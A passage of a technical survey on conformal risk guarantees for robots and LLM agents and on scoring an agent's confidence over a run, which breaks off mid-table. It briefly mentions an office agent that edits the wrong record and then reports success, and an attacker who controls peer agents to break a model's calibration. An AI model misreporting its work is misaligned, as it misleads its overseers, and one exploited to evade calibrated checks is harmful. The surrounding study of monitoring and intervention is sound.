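As with the Fréchet bounds, the total risk depends on how much the failures overlap. If each of the 20 steps has a 0.25% risk, the total is 4.9% when failures are independent but only 0.25% when they always occur in the same runs. In the second case, the robot has been far more cautious than necessary. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) show in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that with N constraints, anywhere from none to (N − 1)/N of the risk limit can go unused.

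They expect most practical problems to be near the efficient end, since a collision at one time step doesn't usually imply collisions at others. This assumption is doubtful when the steps are close together. A robot half a metre too far to the right will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. Dividing the same path into 200 steps cuts the allowance to 0.025% per step, although the path is no more dangerous. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) confirms that planners based on the union bound become more conservative as the number of time steps grows, because they ignore correlation.

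The waste is smaller when measured in metres. If the robot's sideways error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, limiting the risk at one step to 5% requires 0.33 m between the planned path and the kerb. Limiting it to 0.25% requires 0.56 m, and limiting it to 0.025% requires 0.70 m.

### Sharing out a risk budget

A chance constraint requires a plan to meet some condition, such as staying on the pavement, with at least a stated probability. The planner looks for the plan that best meets its objective while satisfying the constraint. If it uses the union bound, it can divide the total allowed risk among the steps in any way.

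Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver whose chance of hitting a wall must be at most 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so the driver should take most of the allowed risk at the corner.

Dividing the risk unequally can also make a blocked route passable. Suppose a parked van forces the delivery robot to within 0.5 m of the kerb for two of its 20 steps. Splitting the 5% total limit equally requires 0.56 m of clearance at every step, so the planner finds no route. If the planner allows 2% risk at each of the two narrow steps and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other 18, the robot needs only 0.41 m beside the van and 0.65 m elsewhere.

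*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) presents a planner that chooses how to split the allowed risk each time the vehicle replans. The planner also picks from a set of precomputed rules for correcting future deviations. A plan that ignores these corrections can overestimate how far the vehicle will drift, and so leave more room than the vehicle needs.

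Other planners avoid the union bound. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) uses the probability of failure over the whole path and outperforms a union-bound method on examples including steering a simple vehicle and managing a fishery. It also notes that the best policy may sometimes break a safety constraint by design, because a limit on the probability of failure still permits some failures. Planners can also sample complete futures and count the collisions. As Xu and colleagues point out, this gives a tighter estimate of total risk than separate limits at each step, but a stronger guarantee needs more samples and computation.

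All these methods need a model of the errors. If the robot's sideways error is really 0.4 m instead of 0.2 m, the 5% limit no longer holds.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the error model with a record of past errors. Suppose a program predicts where pedestrians will be in three seconds, and on nine occasions that played no part in its training, it was wrong by these distances in metres:

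0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 2.0

We want a circle around the next prediction that contains the pedestrian with at least 80% probability. With k past errors and an allowed failure rate of δ, we compute (k + 1)(1 − δ), round up to a whole number p, and use the p-th smallest error as the radius. Here p is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the radius is 1.2 m.

This works if the nine old errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank from first (smallest) to tenth. It falls outside the circle only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. This probability doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the predictor, though a bad predictor produces larger circles.

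Stricter guarantees need more data. For 95%, the recipe would require the tenth smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist, so the circle would have to be infinitely large. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 past errors.

The 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine errors we might have collected. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that the coverage from any one set follows a beta distribution, which narrows as the set grows. With nine errors, the circle we chose has a 7% chance of containing fewer than 60% of future pedestrians.

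### One region per step or one score per path

Predictions usually get worse further ahead, so errors at different moments of the same walk are not exchangeable. Researchers therefore collect complete walks and treat each one as a single case.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) calculates a separate region for each time step and combines them with the union bound. For 95% coverage over 20 steps, each region must have 99.75% coverage, which requires at least 399 recorded walks.

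Cleaveland and colleagues instead give each walk one score, its largest weighted error. Suppose each error is weighted by dividing it by the typical error at that time, which is 0.2 m after one second, 0.4 m after two and 0.8 m after three. A walk with errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 m then has weighted errors of 1.5, 1.0 and 1.25, so its score is 1.5. If the recipe gives a 95% limit of 2.5 for these scores, the three circles have radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 m. When a walk's score is within the limit, all three of its weighted errors are too, so the probability that all three circles contain the true positions is at least 95%.

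This needs only 19 walks, and it automatically benefits from errors that overlap. If errors at different steps were independent, the regions would be hardly any smaller, because each step could fail 0.256% of the time instead of 0.25%.

Without the weights, the large errors at the end of the path would also enlarge the early circles. Cleaveland and colleagues choose weights that make the limit as small as possible. They use a separate set of walks for this, so that the remaining walks stay exchangeable with new ones. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) instead learns a radius for each step and scores a path by the most that any error exceeds its radius.

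Some forecasters still report coverage separately for each moment, as *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* does. Even if the region for each moment has 90% coverage, the path may stay inside all of them much less than 90% of the time.

### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, which applies conformal prediction to a robot that plans with an LLM. Suppose the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. The LLM lists four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The LLM then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.

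KnowNo keeps every option whose score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the LLM gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both remain, so the robot asks a person. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it without asking.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. A sequence's score is the lowest score of the correct action at any step, so correct actions with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 give a sequence score of 0.4. The conformal method then finds a threshold that enough sequences exceed. The robot can apply this threshold one step at a time, because a sequence's lowest score is above the threshold exactly when all its scores are.

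The calibration sequences contain only situations that follow correct actions. This kind of limit is a weakness in behaviour cloning, but here the robot stays in such situations as long as the correct action is among the remaining options, because either the robot takes it or a person selects it. The robot can leave them only when the correct action is missing, and the threshold limits how often that happens in a run. This argument assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot carries out its actions successfully.

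Ren and colleagues also accounted for random variation in the calibration data. With 400 examples, guaranteeing 75% success with 99% confidence requires aiming for about 80% on average. They tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted toy food over several steps and did single-step kitchen tasks.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
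| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, no help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failed movements. The robot also asked for help in nearly every sorting trial. A simpler method, which adds options until their total probability passes a fixed level, needed help at 72% of sorting steps, compared with 58% for KnowNo. In a test without the physical robot, replacing the kitchen robot's LLM with the weaker GPT-3.5 left correct plans at 87% but raised requests for help to 86%. A conformal guarantee can therefore hold for a poor model, but with more requests for help.

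Later systems are designed to make the scores more informative or use them for other decisions. *Introspective Planning* gives the LLM a library of worked examples to help it recognise ambiguous instructions. *CommCP* (2026) calibrates the messages that robots send each other while exploring together. It also describes an earlier system, Explore until Confident, which uses multi-step conformal prediction to decide when a robot has seen enough to answer a question about its surroundings.

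### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A self-driving car can break exchangeability by acting on its predictions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that learns from recordings how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. If they stray less than expected, the car can drive closer to them. But people may react differently to a closer car, so the old recordings may no longer describe their behaviour.

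Suppose that when the car keeps r metres from people's predicted paths, 95% of people stay within 1.6 − 0.5r metres of those paths. If the car starts at 2 m, its data show that 0.6 m would have been enough. If it then switches to 0.6 m, people swerve more and it needs 1.3 m. The table compares this plain recalibration with a version that adds a margin for people's reactions.

| Round | Distance kept, plain | Distance needed | Distance kept, with margin | Distance needed |
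| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 m | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 1.30 m | 1.22 m | 0.99 m |
| 3 | 1.30 m | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 1.05 m |
| 4 | 0.95 m | 1.13 m | 1.07 m | 1.06 m |

Plain recalibration eventually settles at 1.07 m, but the car is too close in every second round on the way there. If the 0.5 in the formula were above 1, the distances would swing more widely each round. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) gives conditions under which repeated recalibration converges, and reports success rates up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents.

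The version with a margin assumes that each metre of change in the car's distance changes the distance needed by at most 0.8 m. After round 1, the new distance r′ must therefore satisfy r′ = 0.6 + 0.8(2 − r′), which gives 1.22 m. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this kind of margin to keep the guarantee in every round. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a conformal limit from one controller to the next in a similar way, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does so for groups of agents.

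The guarantee depends on the assumed limit on people's reactions being correct, which is hard to establish for real pedestrians. The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also requires a starting distance that is already safe and a new batch of independent runs in each round.

Adaptive conformal methods don't need a model of how people react. A simple version changes the radius after each prediction:

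new radius = old radius + η × (miss − δ)

where miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 m and δ = 5%, the radius grows by 9.5 cm after a miss and shrinks by 0.5 cm after a hit. Adding up the changes over T predictions gives

share of misses − δ = (final radius − first radius)/(ηT)

If the radius ends at most 2 m above its starting value, the share of misses after 1,000 predictions is at most 7%, and the excess over 5% shrinks as the number of predictions grows. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even if people react to the car. But all the misses could occur on one rainy evening, and the radius grows only after a miss, which could be a collision. Cleaveland and colleagues consider such long-run guarantees insufficient for self-driving cars.

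Conformal decision theory applies the same kind of adjustment to the agent's behaviour rather than to a radius. It raises or lowers a setting, such as how much room the robot gives people, according to the harm or near misses observed. This controls average loss over time, provided some available setting is cautious enough to keep losses low. It still can't limit the risk of the next decision.

### Guarantees for LLM agents

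An LLM agent's actions also determine what it sees next, so Lin and colleagues warn that applying conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) treats the complete run as one case, as KnowNo does. It gives each step a risk score and combines these into one score for the run. The system accepts the agent's answer if the run's score is below a threshold, and otherwise intervenes, for example by searching again or passing the case to a person.

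They set the threshold using past runs in which someone or something has checked each step. With n past runs and a target of α, they choose the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of runs accepted and failed)/(n + 1) ≤ α

For 99 runs and a target of 8%, this allows seven accepted failures. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, but past and future runs must be exchangeable.

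The guarantee limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and wrong. Suppose the system intervenes in 90% of runs and accepts the other 10%. It could then meet an 8% target even if 80% of the accepted runs were wrong.

Opoku and Banahene tested the method with a target of 8%, after making retrieval less reliable and, in two of the tests, tools as well. They compared it with a threshold on the final answer alone, which can miss cases like the one where the office agent edits the wrong record and then reports success.

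| Test | Accepted and failed, final answer only | Accepted and failed, ToolChain-CRC | Interventions, final answer only | Interventions, ToolChain-CRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 0.6% | 57% | 68% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% | 0.3% | 75% | 85% |
| Retrieval for public reading questions | 31.7% | About 0% | 45% | 69% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run. A fixed threshold on that score reduced accepted failures to 1.3%, 0.4% and about 0%, even without adjusting for the changed conditions. These rates are far below the 8% target, which suggests that the system intervened more than it had to.

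The formal guarantee becomes approximate when conditions change, with an added margin that depends on how different the new runs are. In one test, the median estimate of this margin was 0.675, on a scale where 1 means every run fails, but the measured risk was only 0.3%. A bound that loose gives almost no information about the actual risk. The method also includes an alarm that can stop a run early. Its guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm catches every failing run.

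*Conf-Gen* (2026) offers a different guarantee for web tasks such as booking a hotel. The agent makes several attempts, and the method selects a set of them that contains at least one success with a chosen probability. Single attempts succeeded about 60% of the time. The method could guarantee a more than 65% chance of at least one success with fewer than two attempts on average, and a nearly 80% chance with more. An LLM decided which attempts succeeded, so the guarantee applies to success as judged by that LLM. Someone must also pick the right attempt from the set, and making several real bookings to get one correct reservation is rarely acceptable. The paper suggests running the attempts in a simulation and letting the user choose which plan to carry out.

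Calibration can also fail when agents read each other's answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a model that developers calibrate while it answers alone and then deploy among other agents. The questions stay the same, but the other agents' answers change the model's confidence in each option, so the guarantee no longer holds at the old threshold. An attacker who controls some of those agents can cause this shift deliberately. Recalibrating the model in a group would help with ordinary peer influence, but the attacker could then change tactics.

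### Average coverage and the case at hand

Even when exchangeability holds, coverage is an average over cases. Suppose the delivery robot makes 90% of its trips by day and 10% by night. Its regions contain the whole path of a nearby pedestrian on 99% of day trips but only 59% of night trips. Overall coverage is the promised 95%, but a person who meets the robot at night has a 41% chance of leaving the region.

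Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night if they have enough recordings of each. They can't do this for every combination of light, weather, street and pedestrian, because most combinations will have few recordings or none. No finite set of recordings can give a useful guarantee for every combination without further assumptions about how similar situations relate.

The average can also hide failures when an agent acts alone. In KnowNo's sorting trials, the robot worked without help in only 8% of trials. Even if all of those had failed, successes in the other trials could have kept the overall rate at or above the promised 75%. An operator who wants to know how safe the robot is without help has to measure its success in those trials separately.

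## Scoring confidence over an LLM agent's run

Methods such as ToolChain-CRC set a threshold on a single score for the whole run, so an unreliable score leads to needless interventions. Most methods for producing this score take a signal from each step, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words, and combine the signals with an aggregation rule. Others fit a small model to whole runs or train the agent to predict its own outcome.

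### Four kinds of signal

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible token a probability. An action's sequence probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long actions look uncertain. At 90% per token, a five-token action has a sequence probability of 59% and a twenty-token action has 12%. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 90% for both. Like entropy, both numbers measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the action is right.

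Developers can also run the agent several times and measure how much the runs agree, or prompt the model for a confidence estimate. With an open model, they can train a probe on its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | None |
| Agreement among samples | Text output, and a way to repeat the task | Several more complete runs |
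| Stated confidence | Text output | One more question, or a few words per step |
| Internal activations | The model's weights | Little during a run, but training needs runs with known outcomes |

Oh and colleagues point out that most leading models don't consistently provide token probabilities. Repeating a run also repeats its actions, so the office agent would need a test copy of the customer database.

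### One bad step under five rules

Suppose the office agent reads an email, searches for the customer, opens one of two matching records, saves the new address and reports back. It is 95% confident at every step except the third, where it is 50% sure it has the right record. The table compares this run with two others. The sum rule adds up each step's uncertainty, here 1 minus its confidence, so a lower sum is better.

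| Rule | One bad step | Five steps at 85% | Ten steps at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Sum of uncertainties | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Each of the three runs scores highest under at least one rule. If a person reviews every run that scores below 0.6, they will review the run with the bad step under the minimum or the product, but not under the mean or the last-step rule. Under the product, they will also review the other two runs.

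How a sum ranks runs also depends on what we add. Adding the negative logarithms of the confidences gives the same ranking as the product, and would rank the run with the bad step below the steady one.

None of these rules accounts for how the agent responded to its uncertainty. If the agent asked the customer which record was correct before saving it, the third step's 50% would no longer matter, but the minimum and the product would stay low. The last-step rule has the opposite weakness, since its score can be high even if the agent never resolved an earlier doubt. Lin and colleagues add that a score from the final step comes too late to guide the run.

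Different kinds of uncertainty may call for different ways of combining scores across steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) scores confidence in an agent's actions using the last step's score or the mean, minimum or product of all the steps' scores. For uncertainty about the user's request, it uses the first step instead of the last, presumably because an ambiguous request is ambiguous from the start. *GRUET* (2026) averages over only the beginning or end of a run, or only its most uncertain turns, after finding that correct and incorrect attempts at software tasks differed there.

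The rule used to score a run from its turns can determine whether a confidence signal works. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan tested token-probability scores on several sets of tool-use tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the mean sequence probability over all turns had an AUROC of 0.725. The first turn's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.228, which means failed runs tended to have higher confidence than successful ones.

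Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, and 21 of these had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. Reversing the score isn't a safe fix, because the direction of its relationship with success can change between tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the minimum rule had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail support and 0.24 on telecom support, although the telecom figure is based on only 12 successful runs.

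### Which signal works best on the same tasks?

Bouchard and Chauhan also compared token probabilities with other signals on the same runs. They used five models and 478 tasks, with one main run per task and three extra runs to measure agreement. For each model and task set, they took the best variant of each signal and averaged the results.

| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
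| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One question | 0.691 |
| Agreement on actions | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three runs and six text comparisons | 0.603 |
| Agreement on the outcome, as judged by another LLM | Three runs and three judgements | 0.686 |

These averages are optimistic, since nobody knows in advance which variant will do best. Even so, asking the model was nearly as good as running the task three more times. Agreement on the final message did worst, probably because that message is only the agent's report of what it did.

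One of the best measures of agreement on actions compares which types of action the agent used in two runs. If the agent sends messages, looks up a record and updates it in one run, but only sends messages and looks up a record in the other, the runs share two of three types and score 2/3.

Agreement is misleading when an agent keeps failing in the same way. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, so the judge mostly compared failures with other failures, and the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.342. The probability a model gave to its run having succeeded had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 on function-calling tasks, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on airline support. No signal was reliable everywhere, and small differences between methods mean little because the margins of error were typically about 0.10.

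### Counting what the agent observes

All of these scores look at what the agent does. The entropy formula from Oh and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also counts uncertainty in what comes back:

U(run) = U(request) + sum over steps of [U(action) + U(observation)]

where each term is conditional on what came before. Several common rules are simplified versions of this formula. Leaving out the request and the observations gives the sum of action uncertainties. Keeping only the largest term gives the equivalent of the minimum-confidence rule, and a weighted average gives the mean or the last-step rule, depending on the weights. Because a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as its largest term, which is at least as large as any weighted average, each simplification can only lower the total.

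Observation uncertainty is hard to measure. The agent's LLM can calculate how surprising a customer's message is given its own predictions, but this isn't the same as how unpredictable the customer really is. In a test by Oh and colleagues, a second LLM played the customer, and the agent's estimates of how surprising the messages were differed markedly from those of the LLM that wrote them.

The pilot study used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It averaged three signals over each run and measured how well the averages separated successful runs from failed ones.

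| Agent and tasks | Success rate | AUROC, log probability | AUROC, token entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Only the results for GPT-4.1 on telecom showed a statistically significant correlation with success. The telecom set has 114 tasks, and Kimi-K2.5 failed only about four of them, too few for a precise AUROC.

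The pilot used only action uncertainty, so it shows that simple averages work poorly but not whether adding observations would help. Falling uncertainty also doesn't necessarily mean that a run is going well. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. Oh and colleagues conclude that a good model should distinguish actions that gather information, such as asking a question, from those that merely continue the run.

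### SAUP's learned weights

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) gives more weight to steps at which the agent seems to have lost its way. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, define a run's uncertainty as

√(((W₁U₁)² + (W₂U₂)² + … + (WₙUₙ)²)/n)

where U is a step's token entropy, adjusted for length, and W is its weight. Squaring increases the influence of a single bad step. With all weights equal to 1, and with 1 minus confidence in place of entropy, the earlier run with one bad step scores 0.23 and the steady run 0.15. Their plain averages are almost the same, at 0.14 and 0.15.

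The weights come from two distances, which a small language model calculates from the text. Inquiry drift measures how far the agent's work has moved from the original question. The inference gap measures how poorly the agent's thoughts and actions fit what it observed.

SAUP feeds these distances into a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden state from a sequence of observations, as the robot's filter inferred whether a gate was open. *SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, uses three hidden states: on the correct path, moderately off it and far off it. People label these states in a set of example runs before training.

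In one example, a user asks whether coffee helps with weight loss. The agent starts with caffeine and metabolism, moves on to whether commercial weight-loss programmes recommend coffee, and wrongly concludes that coffee is an effective way to lose weight. Its uncertainty is low at every step, but its inquiry drift rises, and so does the run's score.

SAUP can still miss an error that the model makes with near certainty, because its weights multiply each step's uncertainty. A step with an uncertainty of 0.01 and a weight of 5 counts the same as a step with an uncertainty of 0.05 and a weight of 1.

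Zhao and colleagues report that SAUP improves AUROC by up to 20% over earlier methods on question-answering tasks with web or Wikipedia search. Bouchard and Chauhan tried simplified versions of SAUP on τ²-bench, where the best averaged only 0.434, compared with 0.53 for the last turn's sequence probability. They didn't have labels for the hidden states, so this was not a full test of SAUP, but it suggests that the weighting scheme is hard to transfer to tasks without such labels.

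### How UProp works

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, try to measure how much of the uncertainty in a decision comes from earlier decisions. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample ten candidate decisions for the first step.
2. Pick one at random, carry it out and sample ten candidates for the next step. Continue until the run ends.
3. Repeat the whole process to get ten runs.
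4. At each step, calculate the "intrinsic" uncertainty, which is the entropy of the candidates given the path the agent took.
5. Add an "extrinsic" term, meant to represent uncertainty inherited from earlier steps.
6. Adjust each run's total for length, then average over the runs.

A five-step task needs about 500 sampled decisions, compared with 5 in an ordinary run. On AgentBench-OS, a set of tasks on a Linux computer, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 across five models. The best baseline, which averages entropy over the steps, reached 0.748 using the same samples. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593.

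### Does UProp count uncertainty twice?

The chain rule for entropy is

H(Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂ | Y₁) + … + H(Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

where Y₁ is the first decision, Y₂ the second and so on. The terms on the right are UProp's intrinsic uncertainties, so they already add up to the joint entropy of the whole run. The extrinsic term at each step is the mutual information between that decision and all earlier ones, which means the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces its entropy. Adding it back gives H(Y₂), H(Y₃) and so on, the entropy of each decision considered alone. UProp's total is therefore a sum of marginal entropies, which counts shared uncertainty more than once.

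Suppose the office agent picks one of two records at random and then refers to the same record in four more steps. The run involves one random choice, so its joint entropy is 1 bit, but the marginal entropies of the five steps add up to 5 bits. Duan and colleagues state that their total converges to the joint entropy as the number of sampled runs grows, but this can be true only if the decisions are independent.

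Another problem with the practical estimate is that its extrinsic term would be the same whether or not the current decision depended on the earlier one. The current decision's probabilities cancel out of the formula, leaving only a measure of how much the candidates at the earlier step differed.

The adjustment for length removes the inflated scale, but it can lower the uncertainty score when a step inherits uncertainty, which should raise it. The adjustment divides the total uncertainty by the sum over steps of 1 + extrinsic/intrinsic. Suppose an agent's intrinsic uncertainty is 0.8 at step 1 and 0.2 at step 2. Without extrinsic terms, the score is their average, 0.5. If step 2 also inherits 0.6 from step 1, the total rises from 1 to 1.6, but the divisor rises from 2 to 5, so the score falls to 0.32.

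A score can rank runs well without being a valid entropy, because AUROC depends only on order. UProp's lead of about 0.02 on AgentBench-OS is evidence that its weighting contains some useful information. But its values don't measure uncertainty in bits, and they can't show how much of a failure came from earlier steps.

The tests of UProp's parts probably exaggerate the value of the extrinsic term too. Removing it lowered the average AUROC from 0.771 to 0.718, but the baseline that also averages entropy scored 0.748, so the two entropy-based scores must differ in some other way.

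### Linking related steps

An AUROC from Linux tasks can't fairly be compared with one from customer service, because an easier mix of tasks can raise the score. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares methods more directly by scoring the same runs with several of them, including SAUP, UProp and the paper's own RUPA.

RUPA treats a run as a network of linked steps instead of a sequence. Steps can be linked in seven ways, such as when one repeats an earlier action, responds to an error or continues an earlier line of reasoning. Each step's score is its own uncertainty, plus 0.7 times a weighted average of the scores of the earlier steps it is linked to, plus 0.3 times an average of all earlier scores in which older ones count less.

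Suppose step 4 repeats the action in step 2. RUPA gives a repetition a strength of 0.95, then multiplies it by 0.8 because step 2 is two steps back, giving 0.76. The ordinary link to step 3 has a strength of 0.35. If step 2 scored 0.6, step 3 scored 0.1 and no other links apply, the weighted average is 0.44, compared with 0.35 if both steps counted equally. This example omits a factor that RUPA learns for each kind of link, without needing to know which runs succeeded.

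The software finds many of these links from similar wording or from cue words such as "therefore", "instead" and "error", so the links are only a rough guide to which steps really depend on each other. If the office agent copies a wrong account number without any such cue, RUPA may not connect the copy to its source.

The comparison covered six open models on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench-2 (command-line tasks) and GAIA (general assistant questions). The table gives each model's average AUROC across the three benchmarks.

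| Model | Token entropy | SAUP | UProp | RUPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and the highest average for every model. UProp beat it on τ²-bench with Gemma4-31B (0.887 to 0.877) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.716 to 0.577). Ma and colleagues wrote their own versions of SAUP and UProp because neither had public code, so the original methods might do better. The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of method.

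The links seem to matter. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random ones lowered the average from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing them did. The score also helped in choosing actions. Qwen3.5-27B completed 21% of Terminal-Bench-2 tasks when it took the candidate action with the lowest RUPA score at each step, compared with 14% when it used entropy and 11% when it chose at random.

### Fitting a model to the whole run

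Instead of choosing an aggregation rule in advance, developers can learn one from past runs. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu do this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which summarises a run's token probabilities in 48 features. The features fall into four families:

- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- its values near the beginning and end of the run
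- the run's structure, such as the number of steps and their length

HTC uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability. This model has few enough parameters to fit on a few hundred runs. One version also sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. With 100 to 400 training runs, HTC had lower and more stable errors than neural networks that read the raw probabilities.

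| Test | Method | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 |
| SimpleQA | HTC | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| GPQA | HTC | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | HTC | 0.031 | 0.644 |

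On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC almost eliminated the calibration error but was barely better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Most of the calibration improvement could come from learning that the agents usually fail. HTC's Brier score was 0.090, the same as a constant forecast of 10% would get if agents solved 10% of the questions.

This also explains why HTC so easily beat temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the log-odds of every confidence by one fitted number. Temperature scaling can lower a confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below it, so it can't match a low success rate, and its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was at least 0.433. HTC's constant can lower every confidence as far as necessary. The gains in AUROC on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the 48 features contain useful information.

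### Reading internal activations

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal more than its token probabilities. The study ran three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on Bash, SQL and Python tasks of up to ten turns, and used automatic checks to decide which runs succeeded.

The simpler method, the Action Representation Probe, averages the network's last-layer activations at the end of each action over the run. It reduces the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them to predict success. A second method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far the activations move between observations, reasoning, actions and feedback, and summarises the movement in 28 features.

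The researchers applied these methods to the same runs, along with HTC and a calibrated average token probability. The table shows the results averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.554 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
| HTC | 0.697 | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.697 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
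| Action Representation Probe | 0.761 | 0.179 | 0.042 |

The Action Representation Probe had a higher AUROC than HTC in eight of the nine combinations. Measuring the movement of activations did no better than HTC on average, so the probe's advantage seems to come from what the activations represent when the agent acts. The method that was worst at ranking runs had the lowest calibration error.

The probe needs almost no extra computation, because the model calculates its activations anyway. But outsiders can't use it on a model whose weights are private. The researchers also trained and tested each probe on the same type of task, so it's unclear whether a probe for SQL tasks would work on customer-service runs. The probe may also have learned to recognise hard tasks rather than failing attempts.

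### Training an agent to predict the outcome

Hathidara instead trains the agent itself to state its chance of success at every step. When the run ends, training rewards each stated probability c with

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Like the Brier score, this favours stating the true chance of success. Every step in a run receives the same outcome, so nobody has to label individual steps.

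Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop. The table gives the AUROC of each score across individual steps. One baseline uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output, not the agent's confidence.

| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
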